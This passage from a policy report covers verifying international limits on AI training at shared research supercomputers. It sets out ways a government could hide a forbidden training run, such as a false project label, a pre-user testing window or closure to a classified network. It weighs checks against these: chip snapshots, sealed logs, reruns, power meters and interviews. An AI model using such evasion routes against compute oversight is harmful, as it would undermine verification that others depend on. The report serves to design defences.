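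The AI Security Institute says it mostly tests models and studies safeguards, and nothing suggests otherwise. Some of its work has to stay confidential because companies give it early access to unreleased models. A less honest government could give a training team the same kind of reserved capacity and the same good reason for not discussing its jobs.

### A machine that went behind a fence

Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, is the clearest case of a whole machine closing to outsiders. It has 2,560 chips of the type used in Alps and Isambard-AI. It opened in April 2024, and in its first year researchers used it for unclassified work on materials, disease and the electricity grid.

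On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer would move to a classified network and run reasoning models from OpenAI. The laboratory said the users would come from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, but didn't say what would happen to unfinished open research. The move was complete by 28 August, when NNSA (2025), which oversees those laboratories, reported that the models were running. The agency gave plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats as examples of the new work.

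Officials presented the move as something they had always intended. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), Mark Chadwick, who leads the laboratory's simulation work, repeated this but added that the move "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". Both statements can be true, but an inspector could take the long-standing plan as a sign that the move was routine and the hurry as a sign that it was a decision about AI.

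Venado's open users were also easier to satisfy than Frontier's would be. The machine had been running for only a year and was never part of INCITE, so no named projects had won hours on it through an international competition. NNSA mentioned plans for another AI machine in 2026, dedicated to basic science. Users who lose access to one computer are less likely to object if a newer one is coming.

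Venado still had many users after it moved to a classified network. The Albuquerque Journal, citing OpenAI, reported that up to 15,000 laboratory scientists would have access to the machine and the models on it. If a secret training run took over most of the machine, some of them would notice their own work slowing down, but their security clearances would make it hard for an inspector to interview them.

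Outsiders know Venado's size, owner, corporate partner and rough purpose, but they can't see what jobs it runs. The same chips can run a finished model or train a new one, and the public announcements would read the same in either case.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States has given its largest open supercomputers a new official purpose alongside their old one. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed the executive order for the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy (DOE) to build a platform for AI-driven science. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes the order's description of computers "capable of supporting large-scale model training, simulation, and inference", which include the national laboratories' supercomputers. The mission's collaborators include Google, Anthropic and NVIDIA, according to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis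 Mission’ Research Platform* (2025).

DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists the computing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley first among the partners in the American Science Cloud, a shared system that will give researchers access to the department's machines. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* names Aurora as one of the mission's resources.

A natural worry is that this would come out of the scientists' share. So far there is little sign of it. OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) still offers up to 60% of Frontier and Aurora, and INCITE (2026) describes the usual division of the rest, with the 10% of discretionary time covering the centres' "strategic programs" as well. ALCC's pool has even grown:

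| ALCC time (million node-hours) | Spring 2024 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, total | 22 | 20 |
| Frontier, largest request | 5.5 | 2 |
| Aurora, total | 5.5 | 16 |
| Aurora, largest request | 1.38 | 2 |
| All machines, total | 31.8 | 40.25 |

The earlier figures are from DOE's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* and the later ones from the updated version. Most of the growth is on Aurora, which was still new in 2024. The lower cap on Frontier matters more for diversion. At 30% of peak, a project that received the old maximum of 5.5 million node-hours could have trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The new maximum allows about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DOE introduced the cap to spread the hours more fairly, but it also makes one very large award harder to hide among the others.

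Polaris is the exception. INCITE projects used most of its delivered hours in 2024, but the program no longer offers it. Applicants for 2027 could learn this from a single line in the slides of INCITE's webinar. Polaris is small and ageing, and there is no reason to think its hours were used improperly. Its withdrawal from the main competition looked routine, yet INCITE's old target of 2.5 million node-hours there would have provided around 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a year, more than three times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

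Genesis will probably rely more on new machines than on old ones. At Argonne, DOE is building Solstice and Equinox with NVIDIA and Oracle, and ALCF says both are at an early stage. NVIDIA's Ian Buck, quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission spurs new government industry partnership model*, says they will use the same hardware and software as the major AI laboratories. It is still unclear how the partners will divide computing time on them, whereas on Lux, Genesis and AMD each have about half. As with Isambard-AI, scientists have no existing time on these machines to lose.

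The Genesis Mission makes it easier to hide the purpose of a training run, because large-scale training is now one of the government's stated uses for its research machines. If a future agreement banned some training and allowed the rest, operators could truthfully label a forbidden run "Genesis", so an inspector would have to ask how large each Genesis run was. NNSA, which already runs Venado on a classified network, is handling the mission's security-related challenges through a separate process.

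### The months before users arrive

Every new supercomputer goes through a period when it is complete, or nearly complete, but has very few outside users. During this time, engineers run test programs across the whole machine, replace faulty parts and check that it meets the contract. Frontier topped the TOP500 list in May 2022, while OLCF's 2021 assessment expected it to enter service at the start of 2023. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, the much larger second part of Isambard-AI was installed in early 2025, passed its acceptance tests in the middle of the year and received its first ordinary users in August.

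The months between installation and the first users suit a diverter because there are no allocations to cut and no queue to lengthen. Very high power use is also normal then, since the tests are designed to push the machine to its limits. At the rate Apertus achieved, Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 68 days, which would leave some time for real testing before the first users arrive.

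A government could also extend the testing period before a machine opens to ordinary users. Isambard-AI's grant planned for research to begin in December 2024, and its terms warned that matters outside the university's control might slow the work. Ordinary users arrived about eight months later than planned. Such delays are common in large computing projects, so a few extra months of "testing" would not seem unusual.

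The main obstacle for the diverter is that the machine is still unreliable. New hardware breaks down far more often than hardware that has been running for a year, and the manufacturer's engineers have to be there to fix it. A training run would keep crashing, and it would compete for nodes with the people trying to make them reliable. It would probably achieve well below 30% of peak. Some outsiders may also be present. UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* invited researchers to apply for early access during the testing of Isambard-AI and Dawn, though UKRI chose whom to admit and could presumably have admitted fewer.

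An agreement that starts counting when a machine opens to users would miss this period entirely. It should start when the chips are delivered.

### What an inspector would learn from an announcement

In each case, outsiders learned that the government had taken or reserved computing time. The cases differ in how much anyone could find out about the work that followed.

| Case | What the government took | Warning | Reason given | What stayed closed |
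|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit's retirement | The whole machine | About a year | Age | Nothing, if it was really off |
| COVID consortium | About 2.5% of Summit in 2021 | Days or weeks | Pandemic | Little |
| Fugaku in 2020 | Part of an unfinished machine | Weeks at most | Pandemic | Little |
| Isambard-AI | A reserved share, size unclear | Almost two years before users arrived | AI safety, later support for industry | The institute's confidential work |
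| Venado | The whole machine | Under seven months | National security | The jobs and probably most results |
| Genesis Mission | Time on new machines, with no clear cut to INCITE on Frontier or Aurora | Varies | AI for science | Partners' own work and the security projects |

When a reassignment is public, an inspector knows which machine is involved, how many chips it has and when its use changed, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on what it could train. At the rate of the Apertus run, all of Venado would take about two weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP, nearly five months to reach 10^25 and four years to reach 10^26. Under an agreement with a limit of 10^26, an inspector could tolerate not knowing what Venado was running for a year or two, but two weeks would be too long under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

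Frontier would be a more serious loss, since the whole machine could reach 10^26 FLOP in 8.4 months. If the United States announced Frontier's move to a classified network, thousands of users would object and foreign governments would hear about it the same day, but those users couldn't report how the machine was used afterward. The operator would no longer need to falsify accounts or invent projects, so it might need somewhat fewer than the 28 to 80 people estimated for a covert run, and nearly all of them would hold clearances.

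The announcement would look routine to an inspector if the government had published the plan before signing the agreement, if it took a small share for a limited time, or if a visible crisis explained the move and scientists soon published results. A reserved share on a brand-new machine would also attract little attention. The inspector should worry more if a large machine with modern AI chips closed at short notice after the agreement came into force, particularly if staff from an AI company moved in at the same time. Venado would have met most of that description in 2025, though its purpose may have been exactly what the laboratory said.

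The announcement of a reassignment is weak evidence of cheating, but it is enough to justify asking questions. Governments rarely reassign a whole flagship machine, so an inspector could follow up every case, which wouldn't be practical with the hundreds of false alarms that telemetry might produce. Following up is harder when the government answers that the work is secret.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement covers a similar situation. It lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the agency, promise not to use the material for a bomb, and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. The agency can't demand classified details of the military activity. A computing agreement could similarly let a state close a machine if it declared the number of chips and the length of the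 closure.

An arrangement copied from the one for submarine fuel would be weaker than the original, because inspectors can measure the fuel when it comes back, but used computing time leaves nothing to measure. If the machine could exceed the agreed limit during the closed period, the other parties would have to accept that risk, insist on some measurement inside the closed site, or count the machine as if it had been training the whole time.

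## Training under a false label, and the checks an inspector could run

When a forbidden run fits within an ordinary award, only the project's stated purpose is false. An inspector can't count on complaints from displaced users and has to find out what the project computed.

### What a label can hide

The simplest false label gives the wrong field, for example when a project registered as chemistry trains a language model. A label can also be partly true, as when a team does AI research but understates the size of its largest model or leaves out some of the training data. Or the description may have been accurate until the team's plans changed.

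AI has become so common in science that partly true labels are probably the bigger problem. For 2026, INCITE awarded 1.3 million Aurora node-hours to a team led from Sorbonne University. The team will simulate how RNA, a relative of DNA, binds to metal ions, then use the results to train a chemistry foundation model called FeNNix-Bio. The fact sheet doesn't specify how the hours will be split between simulation and training. If an Aurora node does as much useful work as a Frontier node, the whole award could provide 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft treaty's ban threshold. The team presumably needs far less than that for training. But an inspector who detected training on its nodes would learn only what the fact sheet already discloses, so it would be more useful to find out how large the biggest training run was.

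Oak Ridge's list of discretionary projects raises the same question. Abraham and colleagues give each project's leader, institution, most recent allocation and usage. The heaviest user on Frontier in 2024 was an Oak Ridge project to build an AI model of weather and climate, which was allocated 20,000 and used 1,900,161. The table has no units, but its usage column adds up to about 6.7 million, close to a tenth of the node-hours the three programs used on Frontier that year, so the figures are almost certainly node-hours.

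On that reading, one AI project took more than a quarter of Frontier's discretionary time and used more than any 2026 INCITE award on the machine provides. At 30% of peak, its hours came to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nothing suggests it was anything but weather research, which Oak Ridge has publicised. The listed allocation is probably low because it shows only the latest of several. A prize-winning chemistry project from Melbourne shows the same pattern, with an allocation of 20,000 and usage of 806,701. An inspector therefore can't treat usage far above the listed allocation as a sign of cheating.

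Some project names on the list, such as "Brisbane", "Bluestone" and "cosmic dawn", are also too vague to show what the work was. Those three projects together used fewer than 200 node-hours, so an inspector could ignore them, but a project with a similarly vague name and a million node-hours would need a proper description.

### Vetting and restricted projects

An export control officer at Oak Ridge already reviews the planned work of every user project before it starts and puts the project in one of three categories. Category 1 is open fundamental research with no proprietary or sensitive data. Categories 2 and 3 cover sensitive work, and category 3 includes work with medical records and technology under American arms-export rules. The leader of a category 2 or 3 project must join a call with a security officer before the project can begin.

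The centre also vets each user, who needs the project leader's approval, an agreement signed by their institution and proof of identity. Foreigners without permanent residence go through a separate approval process, while staff screen everyone else against lists of restricted parties.

These checks establish who is on a project and how to protect its data. They are unlikely to expose a false purpose, because the officer reads a description that the team wrote. But since the review covers every project, the centre could use it to ask each team whether it will train a model and how much compute its largest run will take. A team hiding a run would then have to give a specific false answer, which an inspector could check later.

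The centre's security team also has software called SLIME, which spot-checks file systems for signs of intrusion and for unwanted data in AI datasets. Abraham and colleagues say that future work will let the centre evaluate the language models that users bring in. A similar tool might find a large language model in the storage of a project labelled as fluid-flow research. Inspectors could not rely on the scan if the operator were dishonest, because the operator would control it.

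Restricted projects are harder to check because outsiders have fewer rights to see them. The 2024 assessment lists one discretionary project in Frontier's "Enhanced Enclave", a Georgia Tech study of how to prove that neural networks behave as intended. Three more ran in the equivalent part of Summit. One of those three was meant to train a generative model on clinical notes from a California university, so AI training under privacy restrictions can have a legitimate medical purpose.

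An inspector can still calculate how much training a restricted project could have done. The Georgia Tech project used 42,438 node-hours, enough for about 7 × 10^22 FLOP of training. That is above the draft treaty's threshold for approval and monitoring but well below its ban. An agreement could apply the same calculation to a whole restricted partition. At 30% of peak, 69 Frontier nodes would take a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about 690 would take a year to reach 10^25. A state could keep a partition closed for a year without being able to exceed the agreed limit there, as long as the partition had fewer nodes than are needed to reach that limit in a year.

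Such a cap works only if the inspector can confirm the number of nodes and keep a running total across years. That may be difficult, because a restricted partition isn't necessarily a separate set of computers. Summit's area for protected data had its own login node and storage, but its jobs ran on Summit itself.

### Schemes designed for AI data centres

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check training runs without trusting the operator. Each AI chip's built-in software would save a copy of part of the chip's memory at random times and calculate a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the copy. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would examine a random sample of chips, ask for the transcript behind each hash,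 and repeat parts of the training to test whether the transcript is genuine. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could train on hidden ones.

The inspector needs to examine surprisingly few chips. In slightly simplified notation, Shavit's formula is:

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fM)))] × M ÷ T

Here s is the number of chips to inspect every M days, p is the desired chance of catching the run, q is the share of chips it uses, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and T is the length of the run in days. For example, a run might occupy 280 of Frontier's nodes for three months after passing the agreed limit. Snapshots from before that point wouldn't prove a violation. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, inspecting about 28 of Frontier's 39,424 accelerators a month would give a 90% chance of catching the run.

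The calculation assumes that every chip takes snapshots, which is the main difficulty on a research machine. Shavit notes that the same chips often run other work, such as climate models, and that there is no straightforward way to tell which jobs are training. Until someone finds one, the operator must be allowed to exempt some chips, and the guarantee covers only the rest. The exemption could cover most of Frontier, whereas a company that mostly trains AI models might exempt few of its chips.

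Shavit mentions a possible remedy: have all chips save occasional snapshots, then work out afterwards which came from training. That would suit a shared machine better, but it would copy pieces of unpublished research from hundreds of teams. The scheme also needs security features that many existing chips lack.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, sets out three goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run, and verifying that tests of AI models are authentic. A false label on a declared supercomputer is a problem for the second goal. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Scher and Thiergart also explore network equipment that restricts the flow of data so that chips can do only some kinds of work. On Frontier, such limits would also hurt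 scientific work, because the nodes in a large climate simulation constantly exchange data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, includes a short appendix on checking non-AI work in AI data centres. It suggests several options:

- The operator could move the work to chips that are not specialised for AI.
- It could do the same task with a neural network, so that checks designed for AI would apply.
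- The two sides could develop a check for that particular kind of work.
- The inspector could classify the job from its code or its movement of data.
- If the work is not sensitive, the inspector could use methods that don't protect confidentiality.

Frontier gets most of its speed from its accelerators, so moving simulations off them would defeat the machine's purpose. Inspection methods that don't protect confidentiality are much more promising for open research than for a company's data centre. In a category 1 project, an inspector could read the climate scientist's code and watch it run. AI companies would strongly resist this, but many academic teams already publish their code.

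None of these three proposals is specifically about shared research supercomputers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly covers supercomputers, but how to inspect one with hundreds of outside projects in practice is still largely unresolved.

### Project lists and sealed records

The easiest check is to compare a declared list of projects with the job log. The list would need to give each project's purpose, award, usage, largest planned training run, and code number in the log. An inspector could then spot a project that had grown far beyond its plan or was running jobs of an unlikely size.

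The RAND paper calls this kind of comparison a sanity check. Its example is a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. A similar claim would be plausible from a national laboratory, so the inspector would need a weather scientist to judge whether the resolution and number of simulations justified the computing hours.

For open research, a list like this reveals little that INCITE doesn't already publish. Companies might object to competitors seeing how much computing they do, and a defence ministry would probably refuse to describe its projects. The best objection, though, is that a competent diverter would write a believable entry, for example by listing a real AI project but understating its largest run.

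To make the entry harder to change later without detection, the centre could give the inspector a hash of each day's job log at the end of that day, along with hashes of the programs and input files. The hashes reveal nothing about the research, so even a secretive operator could accept them. If the operator later altered a record, it would no longer match its hash.

Sealing doesn't show that an entry is true, so a diverter who lied from the first day would pass this check. But the diverter would have to decide what to claim about every job before knowing which ones the inspector would choose. The seal also fixes the program and data claimed for each job, which the inspector needs to know to repeat it.

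*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes another kind of record, taken where a data centre's clusters connect to the outside world, which avoids attaching a device to every chip. These records might show a huge collection of text going to a project that should need only weather data. The paper presents them as raw evidence that someone would still have to analyse.

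Traffic analysis would be hard on a research machine. Training produces distinctive traffic between nodes, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the internal network. Scientists also move enormous datasets for ordinary reasons, and universities might object to a foreign inspector holding records of all their traffic.

### Repeating a sample of jobs

An inspector who doubts a label can ask the centre to run part of the job again. Shavit and the RAND paper both propose this for AI training, with the inspector repeating short stretches and checking that the results roughly match. Long simulations also save their state regularly, so the same approach could work for them. The inspector would pick a random moment in the climate scientist's project, load the saved state, run the sealed program for ten minutes and compare the result with what the scientist recorded. A team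 that had been training a language model would have no genuine simulation to repeat.

If the inspector chooses node-hours at random and a falsely labelled job always fails the test, the number of reruns needed for a 90% chance of catching it is:

Reruns = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − share of node-hours used by the false project)

The table applies this to Frontier, where jobs used 72.5 million node-hours in 2024.

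| Forbidden run | Share of node-hours used | Reruns needed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.8% | 275 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8.3% | 27 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 83% | 2 |

Even 275 reruns would use only about 92,000 node-hours, or 13% of a median INCITE award, if they averaged 2,000 nodes for ten minutes each. Expert staff would probably cost more than the machine time, because each code needs someone who knows how to run it and can tell a wrong answer from a harmless difference.

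Harmless differences between a rerun and the original will be common. Shavit expects that repeated training won't match exactly, and a tiny rounding error can make a turbulence simulation drift from the original. The inspector would have to compare averages and allow some tolerance, which could let some cheating go undetected. The RAND paper also warns that an operator might fake results it never computed, so the inspector would need additional tests to catch that.

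The most serious objection to reruns is that they show what a program can do, but not that it kept the nodes busy for all the hours charged. A project might do a little real science and exaggerate how long it took. The RAND paper therefore combines reruns with physical measurements to check that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the machine's activity.

Reruns also expose more of a project's work than lists or hashes do. An open research team may not mind, but a company or a hospital would. The RAND paper suggests using small clusters that both sides guard, with the operator controlling what information leaves and the inspector controlling the hardware. But a small cluster can't repeat a simulation that needs 5,000 nodes, so the largest jobs would have to run on Frontier again, where the inspector would have to trust the operator's equipment.

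### Independent power measurements

Power meters can help cover what reruns miss. In principle, an inspector could calculate the total number of operations by multiplying the energy the chips used by the operations they performed per unit of energy. But that efficiency varies with the type of calculation, the amount of data moving through memory and even the temperature. The RAND paper suggests looking for three signs of hidden work: declared jobs that seem too slow, chips that use too much power for those jobs, and detailed measurements whose pattern doesn't match the declared jobs.

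Slowness is weak evidence on a research machine, because simulations often leave chips waiting for data. Rerunning the job and comparing the two runs would be more useful. If the original drew far more power than the rerun, or the rerun finished in half the time, the team would need to explain the difference.

A single meter for the whole site would miss most false labels. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That would be at most 2% of Frontier's demand. An inspector would need meters on individual racks or nodes and a trustworthy record of which job was running on each one.

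The same paper says that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics, and a machine like Frontier runs all three. It mentions another possible signal, the share of a program's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. Neural networks do this constantly, but so do some physics codes. The paper also says that nobody had systematically tested such methods on jobs disguised as other work.

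Researchers have since begun to do so. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training on a single GPU. For three of the four, their improved detector caught training at least 99% of the time without having seen that disguise before. But the disguises imitated the use of a finished AI model, whereas a cheater on a supercomputer would more likely imitate a simulation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) has a similar focus. Its measurements include training hidden in periods when the GPU was supposedly serving a finished model.

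Kimpson and colleagues tested eight disguises against their detector in simulated power data. The best one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to produce an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

If that penalty also applied to large models, a model that normally takes 605,000 node-hours on Frontier, enough for 10^24 FLOP, would need 1.2 to 2.2 million. Very few INCITE awards are that large, so the diverter would need to find extra time elsewhere. A model that normally takes 10^25 FLOP would need 12 to 22 million node-hours, which would be hard to find without displacing other projects. Power meters could therefore make shared use a stronger obstacle even if they missed some disguised runs. This is very uncertain,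 because the team compared training with the use of finished models and did not test a mixture of scientific jobs.

Power readings reveal less about open research than code does. A weapons laboratory might still refuse detailed readings because they could reveal when it runs certain calculations and how large they are. The meters could also be a security risk, so the RAND paper proposes simple designs that both sides can examine, in enclosures that show any tampering.

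### Interviews, protected reports and foreign users

Many of the technical checks need equipment or methods that don't exist yet, but an inspector could start interviewing people almost immediately. The climate scientist could explain why she chose her model's resolution, which runs failed and what she plans to publish. Her liaison at the centre could describe the same work independently. People with an invented project would also have to invent its mistakes and disagreements, and keep their accounts consistent.

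On a research machine, the inspector wouldn't have to rely on the operator to suggest witnesses, because INCITE's fact sheets and the Oak Ridge assessment already contain many names. The RAND paper recommends checking interviewees' publication records and professional knowledge to confirm that they are who they claim to be. It also suggests limiting the questions to an agreed list, which would protect unpublished results but make answers easier to rehearse. The main doubt it raises is whether accomplices could lie without being caught, and it describes the reliability of interviews as unclear.

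Protected reporting gives staff a way to volunteer information. Under the RAND proposal, employees would regularly visit an office that the inspectors had secured, and all visits would last equally long so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. During a visit, an employee could use a closely supervised computer to read the operator's declarations about her own work. She could point out a discrepancy, such as a job declared as using 200 nodes that had used 2,000, even if she didn't know that anyone had broken the agreement.

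The proposal also includes financial rewards and the possibility of asylum. Employees could report suspected violations within agreed limits but could not hand over code or data. The best objection is that a government could confine the work to a few loyal people, who could probably keep the secret long enough to finish a training run. Secrecy is easier if the run stays within one award, because nobody has to fake outages or alter accounts. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 named contributors, according to the RAND paper, but a team adapting existing software on Frontier could be far smaller. The paper also predicts that automation will reduce the number of people needed for AI development.

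The RAND paper's interviews and reporting programs are aimed mainly at employees. A research centre also has foreign users, and an agreement could guarantee some of them a place on site. A visiting plasma physicist would know many people in her field and might wonder why none of them had heard of a large plasma project at the centre. She couldn't open the project's files, though, and probably wouldn't have access to the Enhanced Enclave.

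The host government would also decide which foreigners to admit. Oak Ridge requires special approval for most foreigners even to use its machines remotely, so officials could turn away the people most likely to notice something. If visiting scientists had a duty to report to an inspector, the host's security service would treat them as possible spies, and ordinary scientific exchanges could suffer. Official inspectors would probably be better for the job. The host could still obstruct them, but it would have to explain its reasons to the other parties.
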